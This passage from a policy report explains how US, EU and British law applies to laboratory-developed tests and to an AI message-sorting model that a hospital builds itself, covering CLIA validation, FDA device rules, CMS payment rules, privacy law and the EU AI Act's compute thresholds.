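The list ends with any other characteristic "required for test performance", as FindLaw's *Standard* reproduces it. The laboratory then uses its findings to decide how to calibrate the test and what controls to run, and has to document everything. The rule doesn't cover test systems that a laboratory was using before 24 April 2003.

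The regulation sets no minimum number of samples. This lets a laboratory do a small study for a rare disease, where collecting 40 samples may take years, but it also lets a careless laboratory do very little. In practice, laboratories often follow voluntary guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, and accreditors' inspectors know what is normal.

### A blood test used on drain fluid

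Suppose the 200-bed hospital's laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. FDA cleared the test for blood and urine. A surgeon wants to use it on fluid from a patient's abdominal drain to find out whether urine is leaking into the abdomen. Urine contains far more creatinine than blood, so a high result suggests a leak.

The laboratory would use the same machine and reagents, but FDA never cleared the test for drain fluid. The laboratory has therefore modified the test and must establish its performance. Drain fluid can be thicker than blood serum and can contain bile or pus, any of which might distort the reading. The table compares the typical number of samples needed to establish the test's performance on drain fluid with the number needed to verify it on blood.

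| Characteristic | Verifying on blood | Establishing on drain fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 patient samples, compared with the old method | 40 fluid samples, compared with another laboratory's validated method |
| Precision | 2 samples, 5 times a day for 5 days (50 results) | 2 samples, 4 times a day for 20 days (160 results) |
| Analytical sensitivity | Manufacturer's figure | 60 results from blank samples and 60 from very weak ones |
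| Analytical specificity | Manufacturer's figure | 3 likely contaminants, 5 results with each and 5 without (30 results) |
| Reportable range | 3 levels, 3 times each (9 results) | 5 levels, 3 times each (15 results) |
| Reference interval | 20 healthy people | 120 healthy people, if any could provide a sample |

Verifying a test's performance takes about 100 results, and establishing it takes about 365, even without counting those for a reference interval. These numbers are conventions, and a small laboratory might reasonably use fewer for a fluid it seldom receives. A test for high levels also hardly needs 120 measurements to find the lowest amount it can detect.

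If no other laboratory has a validated method for drain fluid, the laboratory can add a known amount of creatinine and see how much the machine finds. It might mix nine parts of a fluid that reads 1.0 mg/dL with one part of a solution at 50 mg/dL. The mixture should contain

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 mg/dL

of which 5.0 came from the solution. If the machine reads 5.6, it has found 4.7 of the added 5.0, or 94%. Before starting, the director should have decided what counts as a pass, such as 90% to 110%. Choosing the limit afterwards would make it easy to accept whatever result came out.

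The reference interval shows why the regulation says to establish these characteristics "as applicable". Healthy people don't have surgical drains, so the laboratory can't establish a normal range for drain fluid. It would probably tell surgeons to compare the result with one from the patient's own blood, taken at about the same time.

Even a study that follows the conventions can miss an occasional serious error. If something in the fluid badly distorts 1 result in 20, the chance that 40 samples include no such result is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 20 samples, it is 36%. The laboratory is more likely to catch such errors if it tests difficult samples, such as fluid stained with bile, instead of whatever arrives first.

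### What CLIA leaves out

The drain-fluid study would show that the laboratory can measure creatinine, but not how much creatinine indicates a urine leak or how often a surgeon who relied on the result would operate unnecessarily. Those are questions of clinical validity, and CLIA doesn't itself require the laboratory to answer them. The director does have to choose methods that give results good enough for patient care and make sure that someone is available to advise doctors on what results mean. A conscientious director would therefore read the research on urine leaks before offering the test, but an inspector could find every item on the list in order even if the director hadn't.

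The timing of inspections is a second weakness. A laboratory must finish its study before it reports results, but an inspector usually sees the study only after patients have had the test. If the laboratory starts using the drain-fluid test a week after an inspection, almost two years could pass before an outsider sees the data. Inspectors also check only some of the tests in a large laboratory, so they may not choose this one.

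CLIA also doesn't create a public record of LDTs. CMS publishes a yearly registry of laboratories that got into trouble, which includes those that have lost their accreditation, that CMS has sued, or that Medicare has excluded (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). A doctor could use it to avoid a dishonest laboratory, but not to find out who makes a particular test or how well it works. H.R. 8890 would address both the lack of a public record and clinical validity, but Congress hasn't passed it.

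### How New York reviews tests before use

New York State partly fills these gaps. CMS accepts the state's licensing system in place of CLIA for most laboratories there, and New York requires laboratories elsewhere to hold a permit if they test samples from the state. A laboratory that wants to use an LDT on those samples must send the state its validation data.

State scientists review the test's design and how accurately it measures, and ask for evidence that the result is clinically meaningful. The laboratory has to wait for approval before using a test that the state considers high risk, but it can often start using a lower-risk test while the review is pending. The review lets the state question a doubtful test before patients depend on it, which appears to be needed often, judging by the state's figures on deficient applications.

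Patients in other states benefit too, because a national laboratory that fixes a test for New York will probably use the same version everywhere. But the system doesn't cover a hospital in Ohio that makes a test for its own patients, since none of its samples come from New York. That hospital is the closest match to one that fine-tunes its own model. New York's experience still suggests that regulators can review tests before use without ending local test-making, though this depends on having enough expert staff to read the applications.

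### The July 2026 request for information

CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued their request for comments on the CLIA regulations on 16 July 2026. Several of the questions concern the weaknesses above.

The agencies ask what difficulties laboratories have in establishing performance for tests that FDA hasn't cleared, how laboratories decide what counts as a pass, and how they commonly modify cleared tests. The agencies also ask whether newer methods have characteristics that the rules don't cover, and Epstein Becker Green reports that clinical validity is one of the examples given. This is only an example in a question, and Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) warns against reading it as a proposal. Still, it suggests that the agencies either don't think the catch-all at the end of section 493.1253 already requires clinical validity or aren't sure.

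The agencies also ask about algorithms and AI. They want to know when laboratories use software to interpret genetic tests or tissue slides, and how the laboratories check that it works. The questions cover the whole system, including image quality, computers and monitors, because an accurate algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the scanner blurs the slide. Another question is whether the rules for high-complexity tests should cover automation and cloud computing.

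The hardest question is how CLIA should treat facilities that handle data but no specimens. A laboratory sends them a genetic sequence or a digital image, and they return an interpretation or a risk score. According to Epstein Becker Green, the general view, based on CMS guidance, is that CLIA doesn't cover these "dry labs." The agencies are now asking whether dry labs should need a certificate and what part they play in producing a result.

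In *The Future of Lab Compliance* (2026), Lippiello and Maitland, lawyers who advise laboratories, recommend that data-only businesses prepare for possible CLIA oversight and predict that more detailed rules for validating LDTs may follow. The comment period closed on 14 September 2026. Epstein Becker Green thinks formal rulemaking on some topics is possible, "if not likely", within one to three years.

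A new rule would also have to fit the CLIA statute, which covers the examination of materials from the human body. Since *Loper Bright*, CMS can't count on courts to accept a broad reading of that phrase. CMS could argue that a scanned slide still carries information from the patient's tissue, but it would have much more trouble arguing that a risk score calculated from age, weight and an old blood result is an examination of human material.

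### Is software that reads a slide a laboratory test?

CMS asked this question in one document while proposing an answer in others. Medicare pays for most laboratory tests under a price list called the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule. In July 2026, CMS proposed removing ten codes for software analysis from that list, including some for digital pathology, in which software examines scanned images of tissue.

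Wilson Sonsini dates the proposed hospital outpatient payment rule to 2 July and the proposed physician payment rule to 14 July. Together they propose a category called "software as a medical service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains that, under the outpatient system, CMS would temporarily put this software, including the analyses of laboratory data, into payment groups for new technology. Outside hospitals, Medicare's regional contractors would set the prices for the ten codes.

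CMS reasoned that the laboratory has finished examining the specimen by the time the software starts. The software then analyses data, much as other software might analyse a CT scan, and any company with the right program could do this without a CLIA certificate. CMS also had financial reasons. Laboratories had sometimes been unable or unwilling to explain what their algorithms cost, and CMS thought tests on the laboratory list might be overused because patients generally pay no share of the price.

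Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026), which used ChatGPT to summarise laboratory groups' comments, found that all the main groups strongly opposed moving the codes. ACLA, the trade group that sued FDA, argued that turning tissue into an image doesn't end its connection to the patient, and that the algorithm may be what produces a usable result. It also found mistakes in the list of ten. One test involved growing tumour cells in a laboratory, another required sequencing a second sample, and a third code no longer existed. A hospital might also have to bill Medicare for an analysis that an outside laboratory had done.

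The College of American Pathologists was less committed to the existing price list. It agreed that neither payment system suits software very well and said it would accept a purpose-built one later, but it wanted these analyses to remain laboratory services until then. Its accreditation rules already require a laboratory director to validate or verify AI before using it on patients. Under CMS's reasoning, a company outside any laboratory could run the same software without a laboratory director.

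CMS's argument is reasonable for a calculation that uses finished laboratory results but weak for software that reads slides, because its output can depend on how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Someone has to check the algorithm with that laboratory's own slides, and CLIA already makes a director responsible for this kind of work. How Medicare pays for a test needn't determine who checks it, and CMS could have moved the codes without saying that no certified laboratory was necessary. ACLA suggested instead leaving the codes where they were and paying only certified, accredited laboratories for them. Most of the groups also asked CMS to finish its review of data-only facilities before deciding.

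CMS issued the year's payment rules without waiting for that review. It finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*) and announced the final physician rule the next day. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that month, but that officials are still working out what some AI services are worth and asking companies for advice. The article doesn't report whether the ten laboratory codes moved or how CMS answered the laboratories' objections. Recognising the category doesn't settle either point, because CMS could create it for software that reads CT scans and still leave laboratory analyses on the old list.

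## Does US law already cover a model that a hospital builds for itself?

Under FDA's reading of the law, the 200-bed hospital's message sorter is probably a medical device and the hospital is probably its manufacturer. No court has decided either point, and the 2025 ruling on laboratory tests gave hospitals a new argument against both. Whether or not FDA is right, the hospital must follow other federal and state rules on discrimination, privacy and what patients must be told, but those rules don't require anyone to show that the model sorts messages correctly.

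### Is the message sorter a device?

The legal definition of a device has two parts. The first lists instruments, machines and similar articles, which the Texas court read as covering only physical products. Under the second, an article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Thompson and Snyder (2023), in *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, argue that the definition has lasted since 1976 because it depends on how people will use a product rather than on its technology. The same language model can therefore be a device in one hospital but not in another that intends it for a different purpose.

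The 200-bed hospital's sorter seems to have a medical purpose, because the hospital wants it to find patients who may be seriously ill. Labelling a message about chest pain as urgent involves a rough medical judgement that the writer might be having a heart attack.

The hospital could most easily avoid device regulation through an exclusion. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them, starting with software for "administrative support of a health care facility". A program that sends billing questions to the billing office would qualify. The hospital could argue that its sorter also just organises the nurses' work, but that argument is weak when the order depends on how ill each patient seems. It would be much stronger if the model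 only separated clinical messages from the rest, and nurses then read every clinical message in order of arrival.

### The exemption for decision support

Congress also excluded software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance binds neither the public nor FDA. Thompson and Snyder mention two formal petitions, one from their own firm, arguing that FDA went further than Congress did in the 2022 version.

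First, the software must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns of repeated measurements. The sorter passes because it reads only text. But patients often attach photos to portal messages, and FDA counts a photo as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A hospital that switched to a model that could analyse photos of rashes would lose the exemption. Readings pasted into a message could also put the exemption at risk, because FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but the output of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

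Second, the software must work with medical information. FDA takes this to include symptoms and, more generally, the kind of information that patients and clinicians discuss when making a decision, so the messages qualify.

Third, the software must support a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count as professionals but an unlicensed receptionist doesn't, so the hospital would fail this test if front-desk staff worked through the queue. It would also fail if the software advised patients directly, for example by telling them to go to the emergency department.

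It is harder to tell under this criterion whether "urgent" is a recommendation or a directive. The FDA gives dozens of examples, and a few resemble what hospitals build.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, for a professional to review | Would not enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for back pain after an injury or in another emergency | Device |
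| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few routine measurements | Would not enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre | Device |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional | Device |
| Gathers possible care instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers | Not a device, if it meets the fourth criterion |

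Within each of the two matched pairs, the difference is urgency, and the sorter's only purpose is to find urgent cases. The hospital could reply that its model names no disease and only changes the order in which nurses read. That distinguishes the model from a sepsis alarm, but less well from the stroke software, which indicates where a patient should go.

The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely mainly on it. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data it used and how well it performed. FDA also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The hospital could do much of this. The nurse can read the whole message, and the engineer could write two pages about the labels and the test results. But the model gives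 a one-word answer without reasons, and FDA wants the user to understand how the logic applied to that patient.

Time pressure is a bigger obstacle, because FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the fourth criterion. The professional probably won't have time to check its output. Until this year, FDA also treated urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion. The National Law Review reported that the new guidance dropped most of that language but left it in at least one place, and FDA's correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference. The change makes little difference to the sorter, because software must meet all four criteria.

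Even with plenty of time, a nurse can't review the basis for a "routine" label on a message she hasn't opened. FDA warns that people who rely on automated systems also make errors of omission, failing to act because nothing prompted them, and with the sorter these are the errors most likely to hurt someone.

So the sorter probably fails the fourth criterion and may fail the third. The hospital's best reply is that the statute concerns relying on software for "a clinical diagnosis or treatment decision", and choosing which message to open first is arguably neither. A court might agree, since it no longer has to defer to FDA. But if a patient with chest pain waits four hours because of a label, it is hard to argue that the label had nothing to do with treatment.

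A model like Severance's, which drafts discharge summaries, has a stronger case for the exemption. FDA lists patient summaries among the outputs that meet the third criterion, and the doctor who signs a summary can usually check it against the record first. FDA's reading would therefore regulate a model that writes one word more strictly than one that drafts whole summaries, even though the summaries sometimes mention a splint the patient never had.

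### Is the hospital a manufacturer?

If the sorter is a device, most of the legal duties fall on its manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service, every manufacturer must follow general rules on registration, quality systems and reporting harm. FDA has usually put AI devices in the moderate-risk class, which generally means the manufacturer must get 510(k) clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A novel product of low or moderate risk can go through de novo review instead. Changes to the product may need a new submission unless FDA has approved a change control plan.

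The hospital's first defence would be that it is practising medicine, which the states regulate. Federal law bars FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. FDA's regulations also excuse licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices solely for use in their practice. Thompson and Snyder quote an example from FDA's 2022 policy on medical apps, in which a "Dr. XYZ" builds an app that records a patient's heart rhythm and lets colleagues in the same group practice use it. FDA doesn't consider the doctor a manufacturer unless the doctor promotes the app to other physicians generally. A hospital could describe itself as a large group practice.

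This defence has two weaknesses. The statute protects the use of a *legally marketed* device, which doesn't help someone who has made a new one. The registration exemption is for licensed practitioners, and a hospital is an organisation.

Thompson and Snyder think that a physician who writes an algorithm for their own patients should be safe from FDA regulation. They don't extend this to a hospital that hires engineers and asks its physicians for advice. In some states a corporation can't legally practise medicine, and state medical boards, which exist to discipline doctors, have no means of reviewing software. Having physicians take part in the design doesn't help the hospital's case, since they do so for nearly all medical software. The 200-bed hospital is plainly in the second group, because an engineer trained its model and the nurses only supplied labels.

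A second defence is that the model never enters commerce, because the hospital doesn't sell it and it never leaves the building. Thompson and Snyder answer that federal power over commerce extends to activities that merely affect trade between states. The base model also crossed state or national borders when the hospital downloaded it. Congress could therefore probably regulate the sorter, but it may not have done so. The clearance requirement applies to companies that introduce a device for "commercial distribution", and a hospital that gives its model to nobody can reasonably argue that it isn't distributing it.

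Against both defences, Thompson and Snyder point to four occasions when FDA claimed authority over people who provide care:

- Hospitals cleaned and reused devices that their makers had sold for a single use. FDA treated the hospitals as manufacturers, and in 2002 Congress confirmed this in the statute.
- Pharmacies that had once mixed a medicine for one patient began to mix large volumes. FDA claims authority over those that prepare drugs in advance for more than one patient.
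- Clinics began to offer stem cell treatments, which FDA regards as unapproved biological products.
- Laboratories made their own tests.

In three of these cases (reuse, pharmacies and laboratories), they describe providers that began to act like manufacturers, either to save money or because a small practice had grown. They conclude that any provider who gradually starts making devices should expect FDA to step in eventually. That predicts the agency's behavior well, but it doesn't prove that the agency has the authority. Since their article appeared in August 2023, FDA has lost the laboratory case in court. The other three cases all concern physical products, such as a catheter or a syringe of cells.

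The closest precedent is a 2011 FDA rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices. FDA wrote that a hospital becomes a manufacturer if it changes such software beyond the original maker's specifications for its own clinical practice, or if it reconfigures another product to do the same job. This describes fine-tuning fairly well, because the hospital takes a general-purpose model released by a company such as Meta or Alibaba, changes it and gives it a medical purpose. But Congress has since excluded most software that only stores, transfers or displays such data from the legal definition of a medical device, so FDA would be relying on the reasoning of a rule that now covers very little software.

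### What the laboratory ruling changes

After the Texas court ruled that a laboratory test is a service and not a physical product, lawyers asked what this means for software. Mintz (2025), a law firm, argued that the opinion implies software can't be a device, because software is intangible and customers usually license it without owning it. Mintz thought this reading could set off "massive lawsuits". Covington's *FDA's LDT Rule Struck Down by Federal District Court* (2025) was more cautious and listed diagnostic software sold as a service among the questions the ruling left open. Another article in the National Law Review suggested that the decision may affect how FDA treats other products with a service component.

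The judge heard little argument about software. In the 2024 rule, FDA had said, partly by analogy with software, that a device needn't be a physical object. The American Clinical Laboratory Association's *Combined Reply in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) points out that FDA's lawyers chose not to defend the rule on that ground. The lawyers said they disagreed with the laboratories about intangible devices but that the court didn't need to decide the matter.

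The hospital's best argument builds on the same brief. The association compared a laboratory's procedure to a surgeon's written steps for a new heart operation, which nobody would call manufacturing. Hospitals have long given nurses written rules for deciding which patients to call back first, and FDA doesn't treat a hospital as a manufacturer for writing them. On this argument, the sorter is a more complicated version of those rules. The hospital uses it to care for its own patients, under its own nurses' supervision, and sells nothing. If combining reagents and machines under an in-house procedure doesn't create a device, combining a downloaded model with the nurses' labels doesn't create one either.

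There are two good answers to this. The first is that the sorter produces the label by itself, whereas a nurse has to apply a written procedure. The adapter is also a separate file that the hospital could quickly copy to many other hospitals, which makes it more like a product than a laboratory's working methods are. The second answer is that the judge relied heavily on CLIA, and hospital software has no equivalent, so that part of the reasoning does not apply to it.

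The best argument that software remains a device comes from the laws Congress has passed. The 2016 law excludes certain "software functions" from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if the definition covered no software. The first of the four criteria also implies that software for analysing scans remains a device. In 2022 Congress set security requirements for "cyber devices", which it defined partly as devices that include software the sponsor has authorised "as a device or in a device". A judge looking for the best reading of the whole statute would find it hard to explain those words if software could never be a device.

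This makes Mintz's broad reading unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital's own model is a device. Software that a hospital makes for its own nurses can be part of a service even if software that a company sells is a device, just as a laboratory's own test isn't a device although a boxed test kit is. No court has ruled on whether a hospital manufactures a device when it fine-tunes a model for its own patients, or on whether in-house use counts as commercial distribution. Because FDA didn't appeal, no higher court has reviewed the Texas judge's reasoning.

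FDA has continued to regulate software as though the ruling had no effect on it. The agency opens its January 2026 guidance by stating that it "has long regulated software that meets the definition of a device". The guidance contains no exemption for hospitals that build their own software, and it leaves the 2022 policy with the Dr. XYZ example in place. By FDA's count, it has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995.

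### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The discussion paper asks 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the answers would inform future guidance.

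FDA's main idea is to assess generative AI devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians. Reviewers traditionally test software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs, but a chatbot can receive and produce almost anything. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an alternative that would start with benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirm how the device performs in clinical use. FDA cites two studies that proposed a system like the one for clinicians, with licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-examination.

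The comparison with clinicians has limits, because a model can lose safety behaviour while keeping its exam score, as the Llama model in *SafeTune* did. The second part, clinical confirmation, would have to detect problems that the exams miss.

FDA also proposes to judge risk by the software's autonomy, which ranges from only informing to acting by itself, and by how serious an error would be. The message sorter would rate low on autonomy and high on severity. It may not need the new approach, since it has only two possible outputs and the hospital can test it on a large sample of real messages.

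The most useful suggestion for locally modified models is that FDA would evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not the underlying model alone. A hospital would therefore still have to test its adapted version, even if the base model had tested well. The paper also asks about device master files for base models. A master file lets one company give FDA confidential information that supports another company's application, so a base-model developer could use one to submit test results without showing them to its customers. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the base model as well as their own after launch. That would be easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters don't change unless the hospital changes them.

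None of this establishes whether a hospital is a manufacturer. According to FDA's announcement, the paper is about generative AI-enabled medical devices, so it is relevant to a hospital-built model only if that model is a device.

The same is true of the first clearance for a product in which patients talk to a language model. UpDoc, which sells software for managing type 2 diabetes medication, announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* notes that FDA's letter was dated 23 December 2025. Patients report their data to UpDoc's agent by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan their clinician has specified. On 10 June, the Congressional Research Service had written that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. It may have missed the letter, which UpDoc had not yet announced, or it may not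 have counted software that uses the language model mainly to collect data.

UpDoc's clearance shows that a company can get a language model through the ordinary 510(k) process if it keeps the model's role narrow. A hospital could apply in the same way, but it is still unclear whether it has to.

### Rules that apply to the hospital as a user

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how American law treats AI in hospitals and found that several agencies each cover part of it, but none is responsible from start to finish. A hospital must follow these rules even if its model isn't a medical device.

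The law that applies most directly is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits hospitals that take federal money, including Medicare payments, from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which covers almost anything that staff use to support clinical decisions, whoever made it. Since 1 May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

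It isn't obvious how this applies to free text. The sorter has no field for age, but patients write things like "I'm 78 and I feel dizzy". A cautious hospital would treat a stated age as an input and test whether changing only the age changes the label, as Shen, Wu and Yu did with their invented cases.

The rule also misses tools that discriminate without using any of those inputs. Conteh and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting it would have raised the figure for Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race, but it predicted future costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that only checked whether its tools used race, sex or age would not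 have found the problem.

Rules on electronic health records affect a hospital's own model only indirectly. A federal office certifies record systems, and since January 2025 it has required their vendors to give users information about any predictive tool that comes with the system, such as its training data, intended use and validation results. Vendors must also let selected users record the same information about other tools. The 200-bed hospital could therefore document its sorter where the nurses would see it, but it is not required to. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these requirements, known as "model cards", as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Dropping them would remove a convenient format for documentation and make it harder for a hospital to compare its own model with its vendor's.

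Privacy law determines whether the hospital may train on the messages. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use patients' records without their permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include improving the quality of care. Training a sorter for the hospital's own inbox is probably allowed on this basis, as long as the engineer uses no more data than the job requires. If the project is meant to produce findings that apply beyond the hospital, for example in a published study, it counts as research, and the hospital normally needs each patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. An outside company that handles the messages must sign a contract accepting HIPAA's duties.

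Under HIPAA, sharing the adapter after training may also count as disclosing patient records if it has memorised parts of the messages. The hospital could remove identifying details before training, either by deleting 18 listed types of identifier or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small, though neither method was designed for language models.

State laws mostly require hospitals to tell patients about AI. In California, a health facility that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This doesn't affect the sorter, which writes nothing to patients, but it would affect a model that drafted replies if the hospital sent them without that review. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has required providers to disclose when they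 use AI in relation to a patient's care or treatment, which is broad enough to include deciding whose message a nurse reads first. Neither law requires anyone to test the model.

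## How do the European Union and Britain treat devices made inside a hospital?

The European Union treats a hospital that makes a medical device as the manufacturer, but exempts it from most of the device rules if it keeps the device for its own use and meets a list of conditions. Great Britain exempts such devices with fewer conditions. In both places, a hospital can usually start using its own device without outside approval.

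If the 200-bed hospital were in Belgium, its argument that it isn't a manufacturer would be much weaker than in the United States. The main question would be whether it met the conditions.

### Article 5(5) of the two device regulations

The EU regulates medical devices, including software, under the MDR, and tests on samples from the human body under the IVDR. Before selling a device, a company must show that the device meets the rules and then put a CE mark on it. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an independent assessor authorised by a national government, must check the company's evidence first.

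Article 5(5) of each regulation lets a hospital make and use a device without a CE mark or a notified body. The hospital must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements that apply to companies, such as managing risks throughout the device's life. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the national governments, explains the conditions in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

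Every condition has applied to medical devices since 26 May 2021. The EU phased the conditions in later for laboratory tests, and in 2024 it postponed the last date, which had been May 2028.

| What the hospital must do | Applies to its laboratory tests from |
|---|---|
| Meet the relevant safety and performance requirements | 26 May 2022 |
| Keep the device within one legal entity | 26 May 2022 |
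| Not manufacture on an industrial scale | 26 May 2022 |
| Make and use the device under a suitable quality management system | 26 May 2024 |
| Give the authorities information when they ask for it | 26 May 2024 |
| Publish a declaration about the device | 26 May 2024 |
| Review experience with the device and correct problems | 26 May 2024 |
| Justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs | 31 December 2030 |

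The message sorter is probably a medical device, because the EU definition includes software intended to help diagnose or predict disease. If so, it comes under the MDR because it analyses text rather than blood or tissue, and the hospital would have to meet all of these conditions now.

The guidance is clearer about what counts as manufacturing. A hospital manufactures a device if it modifies an existing device to create a new one, or makes a device from "another type of product". A general-purpose language model is another type of product, and fine-tuning it to find urgent messages gives it a medical purpose. The guidance's examples of in-house devices include software that a hospital develops and its professionals use on site.

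### Where the conditions affect the message sorter

The last condition in the table is the hardest to meet. Before building the sorter, the hospital has to look for CE-marked products available in Belgium and document why none of them meets its patients' needs well enough. MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes purely to save money, so a high licence fee alone wouldn't be a sufficient reason.

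If the products on sale work well in French and Dutch, but many of the hospital's patients write in Arabic or Turkish, the hospital might be able to point to a specific group with an unmet need. It could also argue that its own model performs better, but a small hospital would struggle to show this. Suppose it tests both models on messages that include 50 urgent ones. The commercial product finds 44, and the hospital's model finds the same 44 and three more. If the models were equally good, the three urgent messages on which they differ would still all favor the same model a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25).

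The justification can also become outdated. If an equivalent product comes onto the market later, the hospital must review its reasons and should start switching if the product meets its patients' needs, though it doesn't lose its exemption immediately. An improved general-purpose model wouldn't trigger this review, because it has no CE mark.

A second problem is that patients write their messages at home. The guidance excludes apps that patients can use outside the hospital, for example by entering medical data that a professional uses later. A broad reading of this could exclude the sorter. But the nurses use the sorter, on messages that patients send through the portal. The guidance also allows a hospital to run its own test on a sample that a patient collected at home and sent in, and a message resembles such a sample. A chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms would be much harder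 to defend.

For the quality system, the hospital would need a written process for assessing risks, controlling changes and handling incidents. It would also have to evaluate and document any critical change, which would probably include retraining the adapter. The public declaration takes less work. It names the hospital, identifies the device and its purpose, and states that the device meets the safety requirements or explains which ones it doesn't fully meet. It doesn't have to include performance figures.

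Article 5(5) does not require hospitals to get approval beforehand. The national authority can ask for the documents, and each country may restrict particular types of in-house device.

### Sharing the adapter with a neighbour

A hospital may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity, so it can share the 17-megabyte adapter with a neighbouring hospital only if both belong to the same entity. One entity can include several hospitals, even at different sites. A single hospital building can also contain several entities, so sharing the adapter within the building could break the rule.

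The guidance does allow hospitals to share written protocols, because a protocol isn't a device. The first hospital could therefore send its labelling rules and training settings, and the neighbour could train an adapter on its own messages. The neighbour would then be the manufacturer and would have to maintain its own declaration and quality system.

This has a safety benefit, since a model that works on one hospital's messages may work less well on another's. But it doubles the work and produces an adapter that nobody has tested. Fraser and colleagues found that the safety of a fine-tuned model varied even between training runs on the same data. The rule makes more sense for an artificial joint, which costs money to make again, than for a file that two hospitals could test together.

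The first hospital might instead process the neighbour's messages and send back the labels. MDCG lets hospitals share patients' samples and test results, as long as the hospital that made the test reads the result. It also allows remote use of software, but not by another legal entity. The arrangement would resemble an ordinary laboratory service if the first hospital's nurses ran the sorter and passed on the labels, but it would probably break the rule if the neighbour's nurses logged in and used it.

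### When a hospital becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of rules. It places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so the hospital would be the provider of its sorter. It would also be the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation using an AI system.

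A hospital that buys a finished product can become a provider too. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that an organisation that changes a tool's purpose may take on the developer's duties. A hospital would risk this if it bought a program for sorting billing questions and retrained it to find medical emergencies.

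The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the base model the hospital downloads. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the summary in the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

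The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose the hospital trains its adapter on 3,000 messages of 200 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 1.8 million tokens. That takes about

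6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10⁶) = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

The hospital is below the threshold by a factor of about 2.8 million. The true gap is somewhat larger, because training an adapter skips part of the calculation for the frozen parameters. The hospital would need more than eight billion messages to reach the threshold.

If the developer doesn't publish how much computing it used and the hospital can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ operations instead for most models. The hospital would still be below that by a factor of nearly 400,000. Even Severance's project would fall far short. One pass through its 99 gigabytes of extra text is about 25 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, which is a two-hundredth of the amount needed.

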